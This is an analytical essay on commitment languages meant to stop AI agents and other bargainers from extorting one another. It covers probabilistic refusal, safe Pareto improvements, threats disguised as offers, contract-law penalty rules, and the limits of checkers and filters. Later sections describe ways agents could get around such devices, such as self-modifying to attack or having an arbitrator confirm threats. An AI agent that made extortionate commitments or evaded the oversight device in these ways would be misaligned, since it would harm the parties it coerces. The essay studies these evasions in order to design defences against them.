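The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested accepting an unfair demand with a probability low enough that the other player gains nothing by making it. Suppose two players can divide $10 if they agree and otherwise get nothing. The first thinks $5 each is fair, but the second demands $6. The first player accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The second player then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so it would have done better to demand $5.

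In general, the player accepts with a probability just below the other's fair share divided by the amount the other demands. The table applies this to the gain of 4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, assuming that Column considers an equal split fair. Column always accepts a demand for half. For higher demands, the actual probabilities and expected gains are just below the values shown.

| Row's demand | Probability that Column accepts | Row's expected gain | Column's expected gain |
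|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 60% | 5/6 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 75% | 2/3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 5/9 | 2 | 0.22 |

If Row knows that Column will respond this way, Row has no reason to ask for more than half, and Column never has to refuse.

This policy satisfies the no-harm rule, since Column refuses only by withholding cooperation. It also satisfies the monotonicity rule for programs, since Column cooperates more often when Row demands less. But a commitment function can't express this policy, because such functions respond only to contributions. Heitzig's analysis also leaves out randomised strategies. To follow the policy, Column would need either a program that can read Row's demand or a way to see the demand before choosing at random which function to submit.

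Column may also need to commit to refusing. Once Row has committed to demanding 60%, Column gets 2.6 by accepting and 1 by refusing, so it would be tempted to accept every time. The restriction on punishment clauses reduces Column's loss from refusing to 1.6, compared with 5.6 if Row had committed to answer a refusal with an attack.

The policy deters only agents that know about it before they commit. If Row has already locked in its demand, Column's refusals hurt both of them. Column therefore has a reason to commit early too, and the two still race to announce a policy first.

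The agents may also disagree about what is fair. If Row sincerely believes that it deserves 60% and Column believes in an equal split, they fail to agree roughly one time in six. They lose 0.67 on average, much less than the 4 they would lose if both were inflexible. Larger disagreements cause larger losses. In the river example, the neighbour might think that a polluter deserves only its abatement cost of 1 and none of the gain, while the factory thinks it should get half the gain, which requires a payment of 3. The neighbour then always refuses to pay 3, and the pollution continues.

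### Safe Pareto improvements

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda focuses instead on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off whatever strategies they would originally have used. For example, the agents can keep their original demands but agree to a less harmful outcome if those demands clash. They don't have to agree on a fair division or give up bargaining power.

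One example is a surrogate goal. An agent adopts a new goal so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the agent originally cared about. It gives in to the new threats as readily as it would have to the old ones, so the other side has no reason to object. But if someone carries out a threat, it does less damage.

Another option is a renegotiation program. It first bargains as the agent originally intended. If this leads to conflict, it proposes an outcome that is better for everyone than the conflict, and accepts that outcome if the other program proposes it too. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, two agents demand 50% and 80% of the influence over a successor's values. Under their original programs, the clash would lead one of them to trigger a doomsday device. With renegotiation programs, both still try to seize control, but neither uses the device.

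The no-harm rule already prevents much of the harm that a safe Pareto improvement would avoid. In the three-action game, replacing mutual attack with mutual defection raises both payoffs from −3 to 1, but the restricted language already disallows commitments to attack. The two approaches differ mainly in who benefits, because a safe Pareto improvement preserves the bargaining power that an agent gets from its ability to do harm, whereas the no-harm rule removes it.

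Renegotiation can still help agents in the restricted language recover some of the lost gain. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) found conditions under which agents would each choose a safe Pareto improvement that leaves nobody worse off than if they had fully conceded. When Row and Column both demand 60%, either would get 2.6 by conceding. Both could get 2.6 from a shared lottery in which they both cooperate 80% of the time and both defect otherwise. The clash would then reduce their combined payoff by 0.8 instead of 4.

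Each could include this in a single commitment: "I will cooperate if you cooperate and pay me 0.4. Otherwise, I will join the lottery if you do." This satisfies both rules of the restricted language. Column gets 2.6 whether it pays or joins the lottery, so Row could give Column a reason to pay by offering to cooperate slightly less than 80% of the time.

A better fall-back can encourage higher demands. Suppose the guarantee always gives each agent what it would have got by conceding. If Row raises its demand to 90% while Column still demands 60%, Row's guarantee stays at 2.6, but Column's falls to 1.4. If both demand everything, conceding gets an agent no more than the default, so the guarantee adds nothing.

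Taking part in a safe Pareto improvement may encourage the other side to demand more, which the Center on Long-Term Risk compares to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It expects agents to take part only if doing so doesn't have this effect. It is considering two versions of this condition. The first requires that an agent's demands not depend on whether the other side takes part, and the second that they not depend on whether the agent expects the other side to take part. It is not yet known which version agents would insist on. Agents may also prefer different safe Pareto improvements, which would bring back part of the original bargaining problem.

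### When one side can't afford to refuse

Suppose a patient will die without a drug that only one company sells. The drug costs $1 to make, and the patient could pay up to $100. The company commits to a price of $99. This commitment contains no punishment clause, because a patient who refuses is no worse off than if the company had never made an offer.

One can still argue that the demand is coercive, on the view that an agent is coerced if it has no acceptable alternative, even if nobody has made its alternatives worse. The right to refuse protects Row and Column because both can accept a payoff of 1, but it gives much less protection to someone who will die without an agreement.

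Probabilistic refusal doesn't help the patient much either. If an equal split of the gain is fair, the price should be 50.5, which would give the company a profit of 49.5, compared with 98 at a price of 99. To make charging 99 no more profitable than charging the fair price, the patient would have to refuse almost half the time, risking death when the company risks only a lost sale.

A defender of the no-harm rule could call this exploitation instead of coercion. The offer gives the patient an option they would rather have, and a ban on high prices might leave them with nothing if the company could then refuse to sell. But this is only a reason to permit the offer, and the price may still be unfair.

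A language could forbid such demands by using a different baseline, such as what the patient is entitled to. If the company had a duty to supply the drug at a reasonable price, withholding it would count as harm. The designer would then have to decide what everyone is entitled to, a decision the no-harm rule avoids by accepting existing inequalities.

Climate negotiations raise the same problem, since a country that faces severe damage from warming has more to lose if talks fail. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* calls the need for every country to benefit "a pragmatic constraint on the level of justice" that negotiations can achieve. It suggests that countries that move early should base their conditions on measures that account for historical responsibility, and that bodies such as the United Nations could propose these measures. This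 could lead to fairer terms without punishment clauses, but a country that does well under the default could still reject those terms.

The company also has a much weaker defence if it made the patient ill in order to sell the drug.

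## How can a threat be disguised as an offer to cooperate?

If a company makes a patient ill and then sells the cure at a high price, its offer passes the no-harm rule, because the patient is better off buying than refusing. The rule compares a commitment with the default outcome, and by the time the company makes its offer, the default already includes the illness. An agent can therefore get around the rule by worsening the default or misdescribing it. It can also arrange for the harm to be done by, or to, someone the comparison leaves out.

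### A tariff described as a concession

Under *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, countries can make promises about trade as well as emissions. Tariffs hurt exporters, so a higher tariff can't count as a larger contribution. The protocol instead uses a variable called the "non-tariff on clean imports", which works in the opposite direction. If the importing country sets this variable at n, and the exporting country avoids a share m of its emissions, the tariff must satisfy

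tariff ≤ 1 − n × m

With n at 0.8, an exporter that avoids half of its emissions faces a tariff of at most 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.

The importer can describe this rule as a reward, since each percentage point of avoided emissions takes 0.8 points off the maximum tariff. An exporter that used to pay 10% would call the same formula a tariff on polluters. The table shows how the tariff changes, in percentage points, from three possible starting tariffs if the importer charges the maximum.

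| Emissions avoided | New tariff | If the tariff was 100% | If it was 40% | If it was 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | +60 | +90 |
| Half | 60% | −40 | +20 | +50 |
| All | 20% | −80 | −20 | +10 |

If the earlier tariff was 40%, the rule rewards exporters that avoid more than 75% of their emissions and penalises the rest.

The protocol starts from a tariff of 100%, so any n above zero counts as a concession. Its designers reason that lowering tariffs is a contribution because tariffs tend to benefit the country that imposes them and hurt the others. That justifies treating lower tariffs as more cooperative, but it doesn't justify starting from 100%, since few countries charge anything close to that.

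One safeguard in the design is that the formula sets only a ceiling. A country can't use the protocol to commit to charging 60%, so the protocol doesn't make a threatened tariff more credible. But a country that charges 10% could still ask for emission cuts in return for a ceiling of 60%. That ceiling has no value to exporters unless they fear that the country would otherwise raise its tariff.

A stricter language would measure concessions from the tariff in force before the talks began. A country that charges 40% could then offer to charge cleaner exporters less, and an exporter that refused would still pay 40%. But a country that already trades freely would have little to offer, since it could cut a 10% tariff by at most 10 points. It might argue that polluters were never entitled to such a low tariff, but that is a claim about what ought to happen without an agreement rather than what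 would.

### Starting the harm first

The reference date matters because countries can change their policies before negotiations to gain leverage. In another example from the climate proposal, country B offers to pay at least $10 billion into a global compensation fund if country E lowers its tariffs on certain products to 10% or less. If E had raised those tariffs from 10% to 30% a month earlier, it would secure B's contribution just by undoing the increase.

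In the three-action game, this trick brings back all the extortion that the restriction was meant to prevent. Suppose Row starts attacking Column before anyone has committed, and the commitment device uses the current situation as the default. Column now gets −3 and Row gets −1. Row offers to switch from attacking to defecting if Column cooperates. Accepting would raise Column's payoff from −3 to 0, so the offer passes the test, and Row gets 5.

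The device can avoid this by defining the default as what the agents would do without commitments, regardless of what they are doing now. If Column refused, Row would stop attacking, because Row does better by defecting. So the default is still mutual defection, and Row's offer leaves Column one point worse off than that.

This definition doesn't help if the harm is worth continuing once it has started. Suppose the factory in the river example currently runs a clean process, which gives it 3 and its neighbour 5. It could spend 2 on a dirty plant that would earn it 4 and leave the neighbour with 0. The plant isn't worth building for the extra earnings alone. But once the plant exists, the factory earns more by polluting, so the neighbour may pay it 3 to go back to the clean process.

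| | Factory | Neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory stays clean | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Factory builds the plant and pollutes | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Factory builds the plant and sells abatement for 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The factory gains 1 and the neighbour loses 3, so the plant causes a net loss of 2. A device that checked only the situation after construction would detect no problem, because by then pollution really is the default.

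The neighbour can protect itself within the restricted language by committing in advance never to pay more than 2 for abatement. The factory would then get at most 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, so it would have no reason to build the plant. The restricted language allows this commitment because it only withholds payment, but the neighbour must know roughly what the plant would cost and commit before the factory builds it.

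The device could instead measure harm from a date before construction, so that a request for money to stop polluting would count as a threat. But if the plant cost only 0.5, the factory would have built it anyway, since 4 − 0.5 is more than 3, and the early date would rule out the payment that could persuade it to stop. The device would have to test whether the factory would have built the plant without any prospect of payment, and the factory may be the only one who knows.

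### Taking away an established benefit

Suppose a state gives its neighbour aid each year that is worth 5 to the neighbour and costs the state 2. The state now commits to stop the aid unless the neighbour supports it in a dispute. Compared with the past, this is a threat to take away 5. But the state could say it owes the neighbour nothing and is offering to continue the aid in return for support.

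If the default is what agents would do without commitments, whether the state's proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the state's interests. Suppose the aid also makes the state's border more stable, which is worth 3 to the state. Stopping would then leave the state 1 worse off, so it would continue without an agreement, and its commitment to stop is a punishment clause. If stability is worth only 1, the state would have stopped anyway, and its proposal is a genuine offer. The neighbour can't easily tell which case it faces, and the state has an incentive to claim that the aid no longer serves its interests.

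A language could treat any regular benefit as part of the default for a fixed period, such as two years, after the giver announces that it will stop. This would prevent agents from using sudden withdrawal as a threat. It would also make them more reluctant to give anything, since giving would reduce what they could later withhold.

Philosophers have debated such comparisons since Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969). *Coercive Wage Offers*, which discusses the later debate, explains that Nozick asks whether a proposal makes the consequences of someone's actions worse than they would be in the "normal and expected course of events". But what people expect can differ from what morality requires. If a slave owner who beats a slave every day offers to stop in return for a favour, the proposal improves on what the slave expects but not on what morality requires. Nozick compares a proposal with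 whichever of the two the recipient would prefer, so the slave owner's proposal is a threat. By the same test, withdrawing aid would be a threat if the neighbour could expect the aid to continue.

Harry Frankfurt objected that this counts too much as a threat. In his example, described in the lecture handout *Coercion* (2026), a merchant raises prices. Customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which compares the proposal with what would happen without the proposer's contribution. The customers would not have the goods at all without the merchant, whereas there would be no beatings without the slave owner.

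The table applies four baselines to proposals like those above. In the third row, the attack benefits Row on balance, so Row would continue it without an agreement.

| Proposal | Compared with the past | Compared with what would otherwise happen | Compared with the proposer's absence | Compared with what is owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A merchant raises prices | Threat | Depends on the merchant's plans | Offer | Offer, unless customers have a right to the old price |
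| A state makes its aid conditional | Threat | Depends on the state's interests | Offer | Offer, unless it owes the aid |
| Row offers to end a long attack for a payment | Offer | Offer | Threat | Threat |
| A factory offers to stop polluting for a payment | Offer | Offer | Threat | Depends on its right to pollute |

The subtraction baseline gives plausible answers in the first three rows, but in the fourth it rules out the payment that solved the river problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describe an account with a similar difficulty, citing Gorr (1986). If Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television watching, and Smith offers to change the habit for a fee, the account implies that Smith is coercing Jones. Most people would say that Smith has a right to watch television, but that answer relies on a moral baseline, and parties to a serious dispute often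 disagree about who has a right to what.

Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive wage offers*, looks for a test of coercion that doesn't depend on rights. Nozick had argued that an employer does not coerce a worker who must choose between a low-paid job and starvation, because the employer is acting within its rights. Zimmerman objects that this makes coercion an essentially moral concept. On his view, a wage offer can be coercive if there is a feasible alternative that the workers would strongly prefer to their situation before the offer, and the employers are preventing them from having it.

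Bonded labour, as Garance Genicot describes it, seems to meet both conditions. Labourers often enter servitude voluntarily because they have no better way to get credit. But Genicot (2006) explains in *Research Statement* that landlords can enforce debts in ways that other lenders can't, and they can use this advantage to reduce the labourers' other sources of credit until servitude is the best option left. Each labourer gains by accepting, given the alternatives, but the alternatives are so poor partly because such contracts are available. A ban can therefore help labourers by encouraging other lenders to offer them credit.

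Zimmerman's test would catch the landlords and the factory that built a plant to be paid for not using it. But the test would be hard to apply with a device, because it requires establishing what would have been feasible and who prevented it. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful and that the right one depends on what is at issue. In a commitment language, however, the baseline has to be chosen before any dispute arises, because agents have to know in advance which commitments are valid.

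Another approach is to focus less on the victim's position. Scott Anderson's *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* observes that most accounts since Nozick explain coercion by how a demand changes the victim's situation, and contrasts them with accounts that focus on the coercer. A language designer could borrow the focus on the coercer by forbidding certain means, such as violence, theft and sabotage, whatever the default. In the three-action game, this means removing Attack. A list of forbidden means is easier to check than a counterfactual, but it wouldn't cover the conditional aid or the tariffs, since giving money and taxing imports are not wrong in themselves.

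### Offers that harm those who refuse

An agent can also use offers to one group to worsen the position of another. Suppose three buyers expect a cheaper rival to enter a market now served by a single seller. If the rival enters, each buyer who is free to switch gains 10. The existing seller earns 6 from each buyer who isn't. The rival will enter only if at least two buyers are free to switch. If the seller makes no offers, the buyers get 10 each and the seller gets nothing.

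The seller offers each of the three buyers 1 for a promise never to buy from the rival. If the other two sign, the rival stays out and a buyer who refuses gets 0, so signing is better. If all three expect the others to sign, they all sign. Each buyer does better by accepting than by refusing alone, yet ends up with 1 instead of 10. The seller earns 18 and pays out 3. The total for the seller and buyers falls from 30 to 18, not counting the rival's lost profit.

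*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) treats this kind of exclusive contract as one example of a more general problem. A principal makes offers to several agents, and each agent's payoff depends on what the others accept. If the principal offers each agent just enough to accept, its profit is the total surplus minus the sum of what each agent would get by refusing. The principal can therefore gain by making refusal worse for the agents, even if this reduces the total surplus. Segal's other examples include workers who agree not to join a union and shareholders who sell to a raider who will loot the company.

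The principal can do even better if its deal with one agent can depend on the others' replies. In the example, the seller could ask each buyer for almost 10 in return for leaving the market open. A buyer who agrees also accepts being bound to the seller if another buyer refuses. If one buyer refuses, the other two are bound, the rival stays out and the one who refused gets 0. All three therefore pay, and the rival enters. The outcome is efficient, but the seller takes almost all of the total of 30. Segal proves that combining an efficient outcome with the harshest available punishment is generally the most profitable approach for a principal who faces no limits on its contracts.

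The buyers may seem to need only better coordination. If all of them refuse the offer of 1, they get 10 each, which is also an equilibrium. But the seller can approach them one at a time:

1. It pays the first buyer slightly more than 10 to sign. The first buyer wouldn't accept less, because if it refused, the seller would have to pay the other two about 10 each to keep the rival out, which would cost more than the 18 it could earn.
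2. The second buyer now knows that if it refuses, the seller will pay the third just over 10 to sign, since keeping the rival out raises the seller's income from 6 to 18. Refusing would leave the second buyer with 0, so it signs for almost nothing.
3. The rival stays out, and the third buyer gets almost nothing whether it signs or not.

The seller has spent about 10 to earn 18, and the buyers end up with about 10, 0 and 0.

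Genicot and Ray (2003) find a similar pattern in *Contracts and Externalities*, using a more general model where each agent's alternative gets worse as fewer agents remain free. They rule out coordination failure among the agents. If the principal can approach each agent only once, it makes good offers to some and then much worse offers to the rest, close to the lowest payoff any free agent could get. If the principal can return to the same agents, they can sometimes hold out for a while, but they eventually accept less than they would have had if everyone had stayed free.

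*Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) studies two possible remedies: forbidding the principal to offer different contracts to different agents, and preventing it from choosing which equilibrium the agents play. Here, both are necessary. If the seller had to pay every buyer the same and the buyers could coordinate, nobody would sign for less than 10. Two signatures would then cost more than 20, and the seller would give up. But if each buyer expected the others to sign, an equal payment of 1 would still get them to sign.

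A restricted language could apply the no-harm rule to the buyers' promises as well as the seller's. A buyer's promise not to buy from the rival can hurt the other buyers, so the language would disallow it, even though the buyer makes it willingly. This would also rule out exclusive contracts that have good reasons behind them. A less drastic rule would make the contracts lapse unless all three buyers sign. Any buyer could then keep the market open by refusing, so the seller would have to pay each of them at least 10.

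Segal's results help show where such a condition is needed. If an agreement benefits outsiders, as a public good does, the worst the principal can do to an agent who refuses is to cancel the deal for everyone. The principal's most profitable contract then already requires unanimous acceptance, and it relies only on withholding. If an agreement hurts outsiders, the worst the principal can do is to deal as much as possible with everyone else. The phrase "if you refuse, I will deal with the others accordingly" is therefore a punishment clause when the agreement hurts outsiders, but harmless when it benefits them.

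Both designs weaken in large groups. Suppose each of 1,000 agents fails to reply 1% of the time, perhaps because a message gets lost. On average, ten replies will be missing, so a single refusal changes little. Segal shows that in such conditions a principal can no longer make the whole deal depend on each agent's decision. This protects agents from targeted punishment, but it also means a contract requiring all 1,000 acceptances would almost never take effect.

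The principal may not even have to pay to cause the harm. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) studies an outsider who influences a game by promising payments, some of which it never has to make. Suppose two firms get 5 each if both use an open standard, 2 each if both use a vendor's standard, and nothing if they choose differently. The vendor promises to pay 6 to either firm if it switches alone. Switching now gives a firm 6 instead of 5 if the other stays, and 2 instead of 0 if the other switches. Both therefore switch, each loses 3, and the vendor pays nothing.

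As with the promised payments in Chicken, a language can weaken this trick by making each payment depend only on the recipient's own action. The vendor would then have to pay both firms slightly more than 5, leaving each with more than 7. But the vendor could instead make the offer to only one firm, and the other would follow without payment and get 2. To prevent this, the language would also need to require equal offers.

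### Paying someone else to do the harm

If Row can't commit to attack, it can try to hire another agent to attack. Suppose a third agent could attack Column but would lose 2 by doing so, so it has no reason to attack unless it is paid. Row commits to defect, and to pay the third agent 3 for attacking Column if Column doesn't cooperate. Column gets −3 by refusing and 0 by cooperating, so it cooperates. Row gets 5 and doesn't have to pay the third agent.

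Row commits only to its own default action and to a payment that benefits the recipient. The third agent commits to nothing. Under a rule that treats each agent's commitments separately and considers only direct harm to someone, none of these commitments would count as a threat.

The obvious fix is to allow payments only for actions that leave everyone else at least as well off as the recipient's default action would. Row could still pay the third agent to help Column, but not to attack it. Row might then get around the rule by promising to pay 3 if Column's payoff falls below zero for any reason, without mentioning an attack. So the language would also have to forbid payments that depend on a loss to someone who hasn't agreed to the contract. Ordinary insurance would still be allowed, because the person whose loss triggers the payment is a party to the policy.

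The threatened harm can also be a sale to a rival. Segal discusses a seller with a single item, such as a nuclear weapon, that several competing nations might buy. Suppose the weapon costs 6 to build, a rival nation would pay 4 for it, and the sale would reduce Column's security by the equivalent of 10. The seller would lose 2 by selling to the rival, so it would not normally do so. But it could commit to make the sale unless Column pays it 9. Column pays because it would lose more from the sale, and the seller builds nothing.

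If the weapon cost only 1 to build, the seller would sell it to the rival anyway and make 3. Column's payment of 9 would then leave both the seller and Column better off than by default. The seller's proposal is identical in both cases, and a ban on harmful sales would stop Column from paying to prevent the sale in the second case. To tell extortion from an ordinary purchase, Column would need to know the production cost, which the seller has an incentive to understate.

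### Harm to outsiders

The deals so far harm an agent to extract something from it. Agents can also harm people from whom they want nothing beyond their usual purchases. Heitzig applies his mechanism to three firms that sell the same product. Each unit costs 1 to make, and the price is 4 minus the firms' total output. Without an agreement, each firm produces 0.75 units, so the price is 4 − 2.25 = 1.75 and each firm earns 0.75 × (1.75 − 1) ≈ 0.56.

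Each firm then promises to cut its output to 0.5 if the others do the same. The price rises to 2.5 and each firm earns 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The agreement satisfies both rules of the restricted language, provided that "the others" means the other firms. Heitzig calls the cut a contribution to a "public" good among the firms and adds that the good is actually a club good. The customers are not in the club, and their surplus (what the product is worth to them minus what they pay) falls from 2.53 to 1.13.

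A simple solution would be to count everyone the agreement affects, whether or not they take part. The cartel would then be illegal under the language, but so would many useful agreements. Suppose firms 1 and 2 each promise to share their technology if the other does. Sharing reduces both firms' unit costs from 1 to 0.8. If all three firms then compete as before, the price falls to 1.65. Customers gain, but firm 3 loses sales to cheaper competitors.

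| | Price | Firms 1 and 2 (each) | Firm 3 | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 2.53 | 4.22 |
| All three firms cut output | 2.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 3.38 |
| Firms 1 and 2 share technology | 1.65 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 2.76 | 4.63 |

If the rule protected everyone, firm 3 could veto an agreement that raises the total by 0.41. Coal exporters could likewise veto a climate agreement, since it would reduce demand for coal. With enough people affected, almost any agreement would leave someone worse off.

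Requiring compensation would separate these two cases. Firms 1 and 2 gain 0.32 between them and could pay firm 3 the 0.14 it loses. The cartel gains 0.56 in total, much less than the 1.41 it costs the customers, so it couldn't afford to compensate them. A language could therefore let agents harm outsiders as long as they make up the loss. But the agents would have to identify everyone affected and measure their losses, and the outsiders would have an incentive to exaggerate. Coal exporters would also receive money for losing a trade that harms others, which many people would consider unjust.

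A narrower rule would protect outsiders only against certain kinds of harm. Customers might have a right to prices that competitors set independently, while firm 3 would have no right to be free of better competitors. That distinction matches common opinion, but it comes from competition law, not from the firms' payoffs. A device that only compared each participant's payoff with the default would allow the cartel. Segal's results also count only the contracting parties, and he notes that an "efficient" agreement isn't necessarily desirable if it also affects final consumers.

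## Can the restriction be enforced, and who would accept it?

Even if everyone agrees on the default and on what counts as harm, someone has to apply the two rules. A central mechanism could apply them when agents submit their commitments, a checker could inspect the agents' programs, or a platform or court could refuse to carry out punishment clauses. Each can control only the commitments that pass through it, so an agent with another way to bind itself can still make threats.

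### A mechanism that accepts only permitted commitments

The restriction is easiest to enforce in Heitzig's mechanism, because agents submit every commitment as a function of the others' contributions. In the three-action game, this function is a table with three entries, and the mechanism can reject it if any entry is Attack or if the entries fall as the other agent contributes more. With four agents and five levels of contribution, each function has 5³ = 125 entries, and 300 comparisons between neighbouring entries are enough to confirm that it never decreases.

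The mechanism can skip this check if it accepts only lists of offers such as "I will contribute 2 if the others contribute at least 3" and always applies the largest offer whose condition holds. A player's contribution then can't fall when the others contribute more.

But the mechanism receives only what agents submit. It can't be used to check whether a country raised its tariffs last month to have something to concede, or whether an agent has made a second commitment elsewhere.

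The agents also have to trust whoever runs it. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes problems that have arisen on blockchains, where users submit transactions that act as commitments and an operator decides the order in which they take effect. The operator can simulate the results and insert its own transaction just before or after someone else's. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, an auctioneer who has seen bids of 100 and 60 could add a false bid of 99 and collect 99 instead of 60. An operator could also take bribes to misreport an agent's program, since no single agent could prove that the operator had lied.

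Cryptography can reduce the need for trust by proving that a device ran the program it was supposed to run. According to Sun and colleagues, a neural network the size of GPT-2, an early language model, ran 10 to 20 times slower in 2023 when it had to produce such proofs. Most systems instead relied on monitoring and penalties, which fail when cheating occasionally earns far more than the penalty. Sun and colleagues mention incidents in which this kind of weakness led to a loss of $20 million.

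### Why no checker can judge every program

A checker for programs faces a harder problem, because no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it would ever attack. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which covers any property of what programs do, as opposed to how they are written, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

The proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it for all programs. Take any program P and write a new program with two instructions:

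1. Run P.
2. If P stops, attack.

The new program attacks exactly when P stops. A perfect checker for attacks would therefore solve the halting problem as well, which is impossible.

Requiring programs to finish doesn't solve this. Suppose a program runs P for as many steps as there are characters in its opponent's code, then attacks if P has stopped and defects otherwise. This program always finishes, but it would attack some opponent if and only if P eventually stops, so the checker would still have to determine whether P stops. Limiting the length of the opponent's code would make the number of cases finite, but there would usually be far too many to test one by one.

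The theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A checker could still accept the programs it can prove harmless and reject the rest, including some harmless ones. Tennenholtz's program would pass easily, because the only actions it can output are "cooperate" and "defect".

A designer can also avoid the problem by removing Attack from the language. Commitment functions are an even more limited language, so the mechanism can check them for monotonicity too.

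### Filtering what programs do

A filter lets a program run and checks only the action it outputs. If that action is Attack, or the program returns no action in time, the device plays Defect instead.

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä doubts that advanced AI systems built with current methods could learn much from each other's code, because they may be as opaque as human brains. A filter doesn't depend on understanding the code, so it works even for a large neural network that nobody understands.

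The other agents do have to know about the filter. If Column reads an extortionate threat in Row's code and doesn't know the device would block the attack, it gives in and gets 0. Row then never attacks, so the filter has nothing to block. The device should therefore show each agent the filtered version of the other's program.

A filter can't enforce the monotonicity rule, because one action doesn't show how the program would have treated a more cooperative opponent. This is the less serious gap, since the no-harm rule is what guarantees each agent its default payoff.

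Outside simple games, actions aren't labelled as attacks. A company's purchasing software might be able to place orders, cancel them and post reviews. These are all normal actions, but cancelling 10,000 orders on the same day could ruin a supplier. A list of forbidden actions would probably miss this. A list of permitted actions is safer, but it would block useful actions that nobody had thought of and would still need limits on quantities.

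### Refusing to carry out threats

If a platform or court can refuse to enforce threats, it doesn't have to stop people from writing them. Leskelä points out that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract requiring the kidnapper to kill the hostages if nobody pays.

Leskelä also considers a powerful central system that would verify commitments between AI systems, and suggests in a footnote that it could include some minimal non-aggression principles to prevent extortion. This is close to a restricted language, although the footnote doesn't specify the principles.

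An enforcer also needs to know whether agents have kept their commitments. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments whose breach an observer can detect from how the game is played. They say this property seems close to necessary for outside enforcement. For example, if Row promises to cooperate if Column cooperates, an observer can detect a breach by seeing that Column cooperated and Row defected. But an observer can't detect a breach of a promise to accept an unfair demand five times in six unless the agents base the decision on a public source of randomness.

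A ban on threats is harder to monitor than a promise, because an observer can't tell from the outcome whether a threat produced it. The enforcer must either see the commitments or forbid all attacks, including those the attacker hadn't committed to.

### Penalty clauses in contract law

Common-law courts have long refused to enforce penalty clauses in contracts. A restricted language would allow most penalty clauses, because the party who has to pay has agreed to them in advance. But the courts' experience shows that it is hard to ban one kind of clause when people can rewrite it as another.

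The UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015) traces the rule against penalties to bonds that were common by the early sixteenth century. A debtor promised to pay a large sum, but the promise lapsed if the debtor met some other obligation. Formally, the payment was the main obligation, but its purpose was to secure the other one. Because of that purpose, courts of equity let the creditor recover only its actual loss.

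The modern English rule against penalties applies only to what a contract requires after a breach. Courts don't review whether the main bargain is fair, apart from problems of consent such as fraud or duress. Wording can therefore matter, because a sum payable for not doing something can be a penalty only if the contract also requires the person to do it.

For example, a contract could pay a builder £100,000 for a job and make the builder owe £20,000 for breaking a promise to finish on time, or it could pay £80,000 plus a £20,000 bonus for finishing on time. Under either contract, the builder ends up with £100,000 if the job is on time and £80,000 if it is late, but only the first contains a payment that could count as a penalty. The judges say they look at the substance of a clause and not its label, which limits such redrafting but doesn't prevent it.

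In the Cavendish case, Mr Makdessi sold control of an advertising group and promised not to compete with it. If he broke the promise, he would lose the last two instalments of the price, and the buyer could make him sell his remaining shares at a price that excluded the firm's goodwill. He broke it, and the Court of Appeal held that both clauses were penalties, but the UK Supreme Court disagreed. It treated the lost instalments as a price adjustment, because Mr Makdessi had to refrain from competing to earn the full price.

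The court decided a second case at the same time, about a driver who overstayed a car park's two-hour limit by almost an hour. Here the penalty rule did apply to the £85 charge, but the majority upheld the charge because the landowners had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available for shoppers. Under the court's test, a clause is a penalty if its burden is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in getting the contract performed.

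The leading judgment also says that a deterrent is no different from an inducement as a way of influencing someone's conduct, and that what matters is whether the means are extravagant. Schelling likewise thought threats and promises were aspects of a single tactic.

In 2012, Australia's High Court extended the penalty rule to some payments that don't depend on a breach. The UK Supreme Court declined to follow, even though a wider rule would be harder to avoid by clever drafting. Crown Office Chambers' *What are penalty clauses?* (2024) still lists the treatment of price adjustments as a key controversy.

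The test can also be unpredictable. *Nuray Houssein & Ors v London Credit Limited & Anor* (2025) concerned a loan that charged 4% a month after a default, which compounds to about 60% a year. Taylor Wessing's *Default interest provisions and legitimate interests* (2025) reports that the High Court ruled the rate a penalty in 2023. The Court of Appeal found that the High Court had misapplied the test, and in October 2025 the High Court upheld the rate. Radcliffe's *The Penalty Rule* concludes that courts are slow to interfere with contracts negotiated between equals, but warns that this doesn't make 4% a month acceptable in every contract.

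A court can revisit its decision on appeal, but if a device acts automatically, someone must determine in advance which clauses are valid. The no-harm rule has an advantage here because it compares outcomes with the default, and so treats the builder's two contracts the same way. But it requires someone to establish the default, which the penalty rule doesn't.

### Commitments made elsewhere

The main gap in all these schemes is that agents can commit without using the official device. The table lists the methods Leskelä discusses and how each might support a threat.

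| Method | Why others believe the commitment | How it could support a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | They can inspect how the agent makes decisions | The agent modifies itself so that it will attack if refused |
| Central arbitrator | A more capable system confirms it | The arbitrator agrees to confirm threats |
| Network of trust | Agents they already trust confirm it | An ally confirms the threat |
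| Automatic device | A simple machine will act without the agent | The machine attacks if the victim refuses |
| Delegation | The agent's representative has different incentives | The representative gains by attacking |
| Reputation | They know what the agent did before | The agent carries out one threat to make the next more believable |

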